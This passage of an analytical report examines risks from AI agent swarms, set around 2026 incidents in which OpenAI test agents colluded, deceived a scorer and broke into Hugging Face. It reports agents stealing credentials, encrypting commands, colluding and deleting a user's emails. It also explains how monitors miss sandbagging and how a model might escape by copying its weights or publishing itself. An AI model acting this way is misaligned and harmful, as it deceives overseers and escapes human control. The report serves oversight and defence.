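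Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with a modest goal can usually reach it alone, but one with a large goal needs more computing power and help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Ambitious ideas may spread further within a group for the same reason. If people keep breaking up such groups, the most persistent and best hidden ones will remain.

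Anderson's argument is plausible but still mostly theory. The OpenAI agents recruited others when they got stuck, as the argument implies they would, but their goal never grew beyond passing a test. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

Cooperation between agents is useful, so developers can't simply avoid the problem by making agents uncooperative. When Anthropic let 45 Mythos Preview agents divide up a search for software flaws among themselves, they found 266. Agents working separately in assigned areas found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because the group could also search outside the assigned areas, and the two methods were about equally efficient in the areas both covered. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods,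 so a company that wants to find as many as possible has a good reason to use both.

Agents trained for this kind of teamwork can also cooperate where nobody wants them to, as OpenAI thinks happened before the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson sees different risks in other methods. If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, agents may take credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it. If developers add another AI system to punish these habits, agents may only learn to be subtler or to collude with that system. Agents also need to resist manipulation by other agents, but an agent that ignores everyone else may become harder for its owner to correct.

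### Competition that pushes people out

The computer scientist Andrew Critch argues that rivalry between agents, which has so far looked useful when it works, can itself be the danger. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI takes over the world. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) describes several such scenarios in which humanity still dies out.

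In the main story, companies buy software that makes management decisions. Those that automate get faster and outpace those that keep people in charge. Automated companies start to trade mostly with each other, too quickly for banks or regulators to follow. People don't object, because goods become very cheap. By the time people realise that the companies' goals have little to do with human welfare, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Industry gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

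Critch retells the story, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up. The ending is the same, because competition leads someone else to fill any vacant role. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the group still gets there. Making one company's AI safer would be like distracting one of the friends. Critch thinks people also need to reduce the competitive pressure, for example with agreements that stop companies from gaining by removing human control.

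The owners in Critch's story run out of oxygen partly because of ordinary misalignment. The companies have opaque goals that early training happened to produce, and an AI system that really served its owners wouldn't let them run out of oxygen. But competition can do damage even when agents follow orders. Each board may tell its AI manager to stop waiting for approval because rival boards have done so, although all of them would prefer that everybody waited.

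The strength of this pressure depends on how much human review slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that keeps people in charge grows by 10 per cent a year. If the other grows by 12 per cent a year, it will have 59 per cent of their combined business after 20 years, and the first will still be large. If the other grows by 30 per cent, it will have 97 per cent. Critch's story works only if the gap is something close to the larger one and governments do nothing for a long time. Such inaction is easier to believe while everybody is getting richer.

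In one version of the story, three networks of automated factories are spreading across the Earth and divide it between them to avoid a war. Each then fortifies its share in case the others attack later. The networks remain rivals, but their truce doesn't help people, because nobody represents people in the negotiations.

### The most dangerous mixture

Human control would probably be most at risk if owners competed while their agents cooperated. Competition gives each owner a reason to stop requiring human approval for its agents' actions, and cooperation between the agents weakens the checks that should replace that approval.

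A fight between agents can do a lot of damage, but it is hard to hide for long because servers fail and each owner has a reason to complain about the other's agent. Agents that cooperate under a single owner are more dangerous because they may go unnoticed, as they did at OpenAI, but an owner who discovers them can shut them all down and lose only its own work. When cooperating agents belong to rival owners, an owner who becomes suspicious has a harder choice, because switching off its own agent means falling behind while the other agents keep running.

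The German petrol stations are a small, real example of this mixture, if the study's explanation is right. The stations were rivals, but their software stopped competing on price, and drivers paid more. No station had a reason to switch its software off, because every station that kept it made more money. A takeover, by contrast, would hurt the owners too, so they would have a strong reason to act together if they saw it coming.

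The evidence is stronger for one half of the mixture than for the other. The pricing game and the incidents at OpenAI and in the UK test show that agents can cooperate where people expected them to compete or work alone. Automated attacks put security teams under real pressure to delegate, but there is little sign yet that they have lost control as a result. Nobody seems to have tested the two together by giving agents from different developers to competing owners and letting the agents either collude or easily report each other. Such a test would show much more about the balance of power than another experiment with copies of Claude.

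## Could people notice and stop the agents in time?

Competing companies would have a strong reason to stop a takeover by their own agents, but only if they saw it coming. To stop an agent, somebody has to detect that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to act, and cut the agent off from the systems it is using. The fifth premise of the warning is that people will not do this in time, and the sixth is that some agents will keep running even after people cut them off.

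### What a delay costs

If agents act at a steady rate, the number of actions they take before people stop them is that rate multiplied by the total delay. The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. That is just under 108 hours, so the average was 163 actions an hour. The pace varied a lot, with daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* ranging from 1,130 to 7,677. The busiest day averaged 320 actions an hour.

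| Rate of action | After an hour | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 an hour (average in July) | 163 | 3,900 | 27,400 |
| 320 an hour (busiest day) | 320 | 7,700 | 53,800 |
| 1,630 an hour (ten times as many agents at the average pace) | 1,630 | 39,100 | 274,000 |

Even the figure in the last row may be too low. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so the recovered actions average about 25 per agent, or fewer than six a day. The agents spent much of their effort on messages and other projects, and Hugging Face could not recover everything they did. If each agent had taken one action a minute, together they would have taken 42,000 actions in an hour.

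The rate of actions can also grow while people are working out what to do, because agents recruit others. If it starts at 163 an hour and doubles every six hours, the agents take about 21,200 actions during a day's delay, compared with 3,900 at a constant rate. More than half of the 21,200 come in the last six hours.

The formula shows which delays are most worth shortening. Suppose a company takes 12 hours to detect an attack, 6 to understand it, 2 to decide what to do and 10 minutes to cut the agents off. At July's average rate, the agents would take about 3,290 actions in that time. Halving the time to detection would prevent about 980 of them, while halving the time to cut the agents off would prevent about 14. Counting actions is a crude way to measure harm, though, since deleting one backup can matter more than a thousand searches.

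### What slows each step

Detection is slow because agents use the same tools, accounts and passwords as staff and ordinary software. Any single request may look normal, and a large group of agents can do a lot without any one of them standing out. Hugging Face caught the attack with a system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine alerts. It took several signals together to reveal the agents. The busiest day of the attack, 11 July, was a Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this attack took longer.

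OpenAI took much longer to notice, although the agents were running on its own computers. Testers who are studying dangerous behaviour can be slow too. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations" during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Since the activity was sustained, presumably nobody stopped it straight away.

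People need more time to understand what agents did as the record of their actions grows. A person who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or about seven working weeks. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would still take 105 hours to review at a minute each. The agents had also encrypted most of their commands, so Hugging Face had to decipher them.

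When an attack crosses from one company to another, neither has the full record. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had known what the attackers did but not that they were OpenAI's agents, while OpenAI had not known everything its agents had done.

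People can interrupt an attack without fully understanding it. Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before it learned who was running them. Fixing the underlying problem requires more understanding, as OpenAI found after it rebuilt its shared service in early July without realizing what the message board meant.

The more it costs to stop the agents, the surer a company needs to be that an attack is real. Suppose an hour's pause costs $10,000 and an uninterrupted attack would do $1 million of damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 1 per cent. If the company can only stop the agents by closing a service for a week, at a cost of $500,000, it should wait until the chance is above 50 per cent, and it will spend hours or days gathering the evidence. A company that can pause its agents cheaply can therefore decide sooner, even if the evidence arrives no faster.

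People can also decide wrongly, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let the test continue. In other cases, nobody has the authority to decide for everyone. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a code-testing system that belonged to another company's customer, so four organisations each controlled part of the route, and none could give orders to the others.

Stopping an agent can mean anything from sending it a message to unplugging a computer. Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose agent deleted her emails, could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. She had told the agent to ask before acting, but the instruction was lost when the software condensed their long conversation. Ending the program that runs an agent is more reliable than telling it to stop, because the agent can ignore or lose an instruction.

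A swarm of agents is much easier to stop for the company running it than for the company under attack, provided the company running it notices in time. Hugging Face faced attackers who worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so blocking one would have achieved little. It had to close the flaw they had used, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials. OpenAI, which was running the agents, could end all their runs from one place.

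The incidents of 2026 support the first half of the fifth premise, that people may not notice. They give less support to the second half, that people who do notice will be unable to stop the agents.

### Using AI to watch AI

No company can afford enough people to read everything its agents do, so companies use AI for much of this work. Hugging Face says its AI analysts worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. This is evidence that AI can shorten the second step, although the analysts were looking at an attack that people already knew about, which is easier than finding one.

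When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate continuous monitor can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 99 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would receive 99 real warnings mixed with about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 840 hours, which is a day's work for 105 people.

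A second AI system could check the first one's warnings. If it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 98 real warnings and 100 false ones remain, which two or three people can handle. But if it is a copy of the first system and makes the same mistakes, all 10,000 false warnings remain, and both systems miss the same harmful actions. Using a different developer's model should help, but it is hard to know by how much until something goes wrong.

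The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of how well monitors recognise sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. One kind of monitor read what the model wrote, and another examined the model's internal activity. With small models, the monitors of internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but those that read the model's writing got worse as the tasks got harder. Both kinds were less accurate when a larger model worked as an agent with outside tools. The institute thinks one reason is that monitors struggle to tell deliberate failures from ordinary mistakes, and models make more mistakes on hard tasks.

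Spotting an attack is a broader task, but it probably involves the same difficulty, because an agent that deletes a file by accident and one that deletes it to destroy a rival's work leave similar records. The institute also expects the first kind of monitor to have less evidence in future, because better models may write down fewer of their steps when doing complicated work.

Errors in the monitor's own reports can also go unnoticed, as they did for a while when Wijk and colleagues used AI readers. During an attack, a security team would have to act on the same kind of report within minutes.

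### Breaking out and escaping

News reports have used "escape" for almost anything an AI agent does outside its sandbox. Sourbut adds insider infiltration as a fourth type of rogue activity, alongside breaking in, breaking out and full escape. He calls full escape and infiltration "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model that chose each step apparently never left OpenAI's computers. The agents were sending commands to distant machines, and they stopped everywhere at once when OpenAI ended their runs. In a full escape, the model itself would run on computers that its developer didn't control, so the developer couldn't switch it off. In infiltration, an AI system works against an organisation from a trusted position inside it. Cutting it off is technically easy, but people first have to suspect a system they rely on.

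An agent's work can remain after the agent stops running. In OpenAI's shared service, later agents used what earlier ones had left, and the security company CovertSwarm describes the service as an accidental "persistent memory". Such leftovers can be nearly as bad for the owner of a system under attack as an agent that can't be shut down. They are much easier to deal with, though, because people can wipe a server and cancel a key without a running agent resisting them.

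Full escape might not require hiding. *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* suggests that an AI could publish itself on the internet and be useful enough, for example as a good coding agent, that people would pay to run it. No single owner could then switch off every copy. But the model would do only the work its users gave it, on machines they could turn off, so it would survive without gaining much control.

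### Copying, paying and staying

To survive on its own, a model needs a copy of itself, a computer powerful enough to run that copy, money or stolen access to keep the computer running, and some way to avoid removal. The UK AI Security Institute built a set of 20 tests called RepliBench to measure the skills this requires. In one test, a model must pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it must rent a cloud computer.

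The UK AI Security Institute reported that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. They did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto a new machine and keeping access to it. The institute thought models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being asked.

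A model that averages 60 per cent across the stages would have a lower chance of escaping, because it would have to complete every stage. If there are four stages and each has a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all four is about 13 per cent. If the last stage has a 20 per cent chance instead, the overall chance is about 4 per cent. The model would also have to complete the stages unnoticed, and the tests are simplified versions of the real tasks.

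However, many agents could try. Twenty independent attempts with a 13 per cent chance each would give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, so the true figure would be lower, and every failure would give people another chance to notice. The scores are also more than a year old, and models have become far better at hacking since then, so the weak results on the later stages don't establish a lasting limit.

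RepliBench barely covers what would happen after a first success. In 2024, researchers at METR analysed this scenario, which they called rogue replication, and found no decisive barrier to escaped agents multiplying to large numbers. They thought that agents could pay for more computers with money from fraud, and that the authorities might fail to find machines spread over many small sites. They did not test this by experiment, and no agent is known to have achieved even a first success.

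### The hardware for one copy

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called its weights. Kimi K2.5, the open Chinese model behind four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos*, has about a trillion of them. At one byte per number, a copy takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, plus space for the text it is working on. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has just enough memory for one copy. Rounding the weights to half a byte each halves the memory needed but makes the model somewhat worse.

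If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. A moderately successful criminal could afford that, but an agent with a stolen gift card could not. One server can also switch between requests from many agents, so a swarm of 700 would not need 700 servers.

Ordinary home computers are much less suitable. It would take more than 60 of them, with 16 gigabytes of memory each, to hold one copy at one byte per number, and they would have to exchange results over home internet connections for every word they produced. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines a rogue system that hides pieces of itself across people's devices in this way, but says it might run extremely slowly.

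These limits keep a large model from spreading like an ordinary computer worm, which can copy itself onto almost any machine, but the model could still run on one rented server among many thousands. Smaller models may also be enough for some purposes. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) reports that the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model with better supporting software to find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos.

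An agent that runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, doesn't have to copy its weights out of a guarded data centre, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. An escaped copy would also be hard to recognise, because many people run the same model legally. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so if a closed model became capable of surviving on its own, an open one might follow within a year.

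A compulsory kill switch would work on agents that companies host themselves, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A determined attacker can avoid the switch by choosing an open model, but police can shut down the server running that model if they can find it. Schneier on Security therefore seems to go too far in concluding that all attempts at control are futile, including kill switches and a pause in research. Its reasons are that most of them apply in only one country and most don't affect models that people run themselves.

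### Pulling the plug

Even an escaped model would depend on things that people own. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. An AI system would need all five to operate on a global scale, though some of them might be enough to survive in one region. People could try to stop it by shutting these down, without having to outwit it. This dependence is the best reason to think that people would eventually regain control.

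Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses by how much they would disrupt. The mildest would affect at most one data centre. The next would shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. The most extreme would turn off power and other critical infrastructure, which would probably interrupt supplies of food, water and medicine for billions of people. He thinks there may be little between the mildest and most extreme responses, because an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve a system spread over many.

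The incident would also have to be over before people turned everything back on. If a dormant copy survived on a forgotten machine, restoring the network would start the incident again. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, has proposed building an AI system to hunt down such copies. Gruetzemacher points out that it would probably have to be as free of restrictions as the system it was hunting.

The reply to the argument from physical control is that people depend on these systems too. In the earlier example, a pause that cost $10,000 was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 1 per cent. Suppose the agents now do most of the company's work, and none of the staff can do it by hand. An hour's pause now costs $400,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 per cent. The company can still switch the agents off, but it has less reason to do so. Several years of growing dependence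 would weaken human control even if no agent resisted.

People can also reduce their dependence on AI. A hospital that regularly practises working without its AI systems can pause them with less disruption, and therefore sooner. Gruetzemacher argues for stronger food, medicine and power supplies partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people will survive it. He also thinks stronger supplies could deter an AI system that was considering a takeover, though that depends on the system weighing its chances roughly as he expects.

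Gruetzemacher's framework follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in counting an incident as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July attack doesn't meet that definition, because OpenAI could end the tests at very little cost. Most fights between agents wouldn't meet it either. He includes groups of agents that compete for resources too fast for people to intervene, but treats them as accidents that should end when somebody separates the systems. He reserves the harsher measures for an AI system that adapts to whatever people do. The warning about conflict between agents therefore depends heavily on people noticing too late and hardly at all on the agents surviving.

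### Measures that buy time

Agents are easier to deal with at every step if they carry a reliable identity. If each agent had to prove who operated it and what it was allowed to do, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on 13 July instead of waiting a week to learn whose agents they were. The AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards agency, includes work on how agents identify themselves and show their authority. Identification doesn't protect against an agent that steals another's identity, as the July agents did with credentials. It helps most when systems refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which will be unpopular while most agents have no identity to show.

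Rate limits reduce the number of actions agents can take before someone stops them. If the July agents had been limited to a combined 20 actions an hour, a day's delay would have allowed 480 actions instead of 3,900. The limit has to apply to the whole group, because if each agent had its own limit, ten times as many agents could take ten times as many actions. Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre could also make it harder to steal a model. Half a trillion bytes, the size of a coarsely rounded copy of Kimi K2.5, would take about 67 minutes to leave over a connection of one gigabit per second, but 46 days at a thousandth of that speed. These limits also slow down legitimate work, so companies will be tempted to set them high.

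Automatic halts save time because people decide in advance when the agents should stop. Gruetzemacher compares them to trading halts and to the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when a reading leaves its safe range. He says they should disconnect the agents if the halt mechanism breaks, and that systems should restart in a restricted mode while people check them. Companies could install such halts now with little political difficulty. But an agent could also exploit them. If a burst of suspicious activity stops everyone's agents for an hour, a rival that wants to stop its competitors for that long has a reason to create the activity.

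Some shutdowns should probably stay under human control. Jessica Ji, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told CNN that companies running risky tests should be able to turn off a model's network access manually. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) also quotes her suggestion that they might fly engineers to a data centre to plug in directly, so that the test doesn't have to run over a cloud network. This is slow and expensive, which is a fair objection for everyday work but a weak one when companies switch off a model's safeguards and ask it to hack.

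The usual proposal is to require a person's approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data or sending money, because requiring it for every action would make agents nearly useless. If 1 per cent of the 17,600 actions in July had been of this kind, a reviewer would have had a feasible load of about 40 a day. But such actions can be hard to recognise. Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a password, yet to a reviewer it may look like opening one more file. Hugging Face had to replace all the credentials the agents had read because it could not make the agents forget them.

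## How soon could this happen, and how likely is it?

Companies need time to set up rate limits, automatic halts and identity checks, so it matters whether they have months or decades. In August and September 2026, several people who work on AI safety or run AI companies gave dates or probabilities. News reports often mention these forecasts together, but the forecasts are about different events, and none is about agents attacking one another.

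### What the forecasters predicted

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet in 6 to 12 months, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He published it on 12 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), so the swarm might have this ability by some point between March and September 2027.

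Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

His forecast is about what a swarm could do, and he gave no probability that one would do it. If September 2027 passes without a swarm doing it, that wouldn't prove him wrong, because a swarm might have the ability but lack the motive or opportunity. To find out whether it has the ability, somebody would have to test the models on a realistic copy of a large network.

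Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, made a much broader claim on 9 September when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk over a decade would be about 1 per cent a year. But *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves, so his estimate implies a lower risk now and a higher one later.

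Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote in late August that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a remark that Platformer quotes. Cotra was comparing how serious different incidents were, not estimating the probability of a takeover. The comparison ran from the known cases of reward hacking six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or opened an answer file, to a takeover of the world that begins with agents taking over an AI company. Cotra placed the July attack more than halfway between them because of its scale, the agents' cooperation and ambition, and their attempts to deceive the scorer. This is a judgement without a unit of measurement, and the rest of the way to a takeover could be much harder than the first half.

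Cotra did forecast in the same essay that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Cotra thought such a group might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain power as the company handed more of its work to AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Agents are able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company | By about the end of February 2027 | "Likely" |
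| Amodei | A swarm is able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | By September 2036 | More than 10 per cent |

Cotra and Amodei describe agents that work together, so their scenarios belong to the collusion version of the warning. Hubinger's forecast covers extinction by any route. We can therefore learn very little from the best-known forecasts about when rival agents might start a damaging fight.

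### Before and after the summer

A hundred experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and launched on 3 February, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Computer Weekly reports that they concluded AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how this might change. They thought current systems might show early signs of the relevant behaviour. The abilities that would matter most are evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

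Part of that assessment soon became outdated. Anews' *Global AI security report warns of alarming risks* (2026) reported that no fully autonomous cyberattack had occurred as of February. OpenAI's agents carried one out five months later. The main conclusion has held up better, because OpenAI could still end its tests easily once it knew what was happening.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a later assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body created by the UN General Assembly. The brief, published on 21 September, covers the Hugging Face attack. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said the attack brought together the three conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses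 to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The three conditions are less informative than they seem, because even the gym assistant arguably met all of them on a tiny scale. The list doesn't measure what matters, which is how capable the agents are and how much the environment allows them to do.

The panel also defines loss of control more loosely than the February report did. Its definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whereas the February report required that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack comes much closer to meeting the panel's definition than the February report's. Readers comparing the two documents could mistake this change in wording for a change in the danger. The documents also aren't independent, since Bengio helped to lead both groups.

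The panel's most serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The July transcripts support the last two points fairly well but the first less well, because nearly all the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them.

### Could ordinary security be enough?

Many security specialists rejected Amodei's forecast within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained about predictions that skip the steps between a concept and reality.

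Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute made the more specific objection that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and a lot of computing power, while an ordinary botnet costs its owner very little to run. The company hosting a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and if the swarm uses an open model instead, somebody has to pay for the computers.

Lee is right about the swarm, but the botnet might soon be able to run without it. Agents could break into devices and leave behind ordinary malware like Mirai, which runs without any AI. Cutting off the model would then stop the botnet from adapting but wouldn't free the devices.

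Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Attackers did something similar in 2017, when they hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. The hundreds of billions in Amodei's forecast would be at least 20 times as much. A takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, but an incident on the scale of NotPetya, carried out mostly by agents, is quite plausible.

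The broadest case for calm is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations took a long time to adopt them. They also distinguished between what an AI system can do and how much power people give it, arguing that a company will usually let a system control something important only after it has worked reliably on less important things. They expected people to keep most systems under control with familiar methods, such as giving each program as little access as possible, monitoring it and building in fail-safes.

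The events of July support part of this view. OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack by isolating its agents properly or acting on the alert in June, and the UN panel's first lesson was also that people had overlooked basic security. But the agents took power over Hugging Face's servers that OpenAI had never given them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends not only on precautions working but also on companies taking them when rivals are moving fast, and OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies, neglected ordinary precautions for weeks.

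The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is sceptical for another reason. He has argued for years that large language models are unreliable and that making them bigger won't fix this. In 2022, he wrote that deep learning, the method behind these models, was hitting a wall. As a forecast of capability, that has held up poorly, since AI has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. His point about reliability has held up better, but unreliable agents can still do harm. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist, and attacked a real company as a result. Marcus signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

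### Who gains from the alarm?

When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might exceed two trillion dollars, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. A company that warns its product could seize the internet is also claiming that the product is extremely powerful. The article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Rules that slow everybody down could protect the companies that are already ahead. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people interpreted the essay.

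AI companies also have a commercial reason to play down dangers that could bring lawsuits or a ban. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the tension between warning about AI and asking investors to fund more of it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September because he thought the company was racing towards superintelligence, wrote that executives express more fear in private than in the press. In July, more than 1,300 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help slow the most advanced work.

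People outside the companies, including Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share much of the alarm. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell sees the executives' warnings as a signal that governments need to step in, because each company will stop only if the others do.

A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to give it even if the danger isn't serious. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is serious. If it is, a chief executive has a 90 per cent chance of warning about it. If it isn't, the chance is still 60 per cent, because alarm is good for business. The executive's warning should raise this person's estimate from 20 per cent to only about 27. Now suppose an independent researcher has a 60 per cent chance of giving a warning if the danger is serious and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The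 researcher's warning should raise the estimate from 20 per cent to about 43. Warnings from ten more researchers would add much less than ten times as much evidence if they had all read the same report on the same incident.

Most of the people in this debate have an interest in the outcome. Amodei names METR, where Cotra works, as the kind of group that should have permanent access to AI companies, so METR would gain influence if governments adopted his plan. Security companies sell more when people are afraid, which is a reason to discount Madduluri's warning slightly and to give Dhamani's and Notch's doubts slightly more weight. The charge of self-interest weakens Amodei's opinion as evidence, but it has no bearing on the transcripts, the server records or the experiments.

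### Past forecasts and what happened

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would advance. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts on the subject gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google and OpenAI both reached that level in July 2025.

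The International AI Safety Report also used a cautious projection. In February 2026, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, according to a passage quoted in *AI Safety* (2026). One study found that the length of these tasks was doubling every seven months. If this continued, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, according to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*.

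At that rate, the length of task that agents can reliably finish would have grown from half an hour in February to about 80 minutes by December, and would have reached an eight-hour working day in the middle of 2028. Agents already often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some of the difference is because "often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", but progress has clearly been faster than projected.

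Amodei has tended to make the opposite mistake, predicting changes too early. In March 2025, he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. In June 2026, nine months after that deadline, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, which is a weaker claim about a much smaller group of companies. He was right about the direction, but his timing is a reason to add some time to his forecast about the botnet. It is too soon to judge his January 2026 argument that world-transforming AI could be two years away, reported in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

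Even a perfect record on capability would be little help in predicting how agents will behave. Researchers can measure capability with the same tests every few months and extrapolate the trend, but nobody has comparable data on how often agents attack. Every leading developer is trying to make its models more capable, which helps to sustain the upward trend. They are also trying to make attacks rarer, and they can change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In Anthropic's experiment, for instance, fights that the older models mostly failed to settle ended in truces when a newer model took part.

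It can be hard to work out even what agents have already done. OpenAI had announced the attack and journalists had written about it for weeks before Cotra examined the transcripts. Cotra still expected to find only a few agents seeking the answers to a test, but found about 1,200 exchanging messages. Most of these agents had no use for the answers.

A forecast can also change the behaviour it predicts. If Amodei's essay persuades companies to be more careful and no swarm ever attacks, the essay may have helped to prevent an attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on people's choices, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.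 Amodei's view is also hard to reconcile with that of Hubinger, who says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one.

Amodei is surely right that choices matter, which makes a single probability harder to interpret. "More than 10 per cent" could mean the risk if companies carry on as they are, or the risk after allowing for how governments might respond.

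### Turning premises into a probability

The chance that all six of the warning's premises hold is the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. That chance is about 0.12 if each probability is 0.7 and about 0.53 if each is 0.9, so a modest disagreement about each premise becomes a much larger one about the conclusion.

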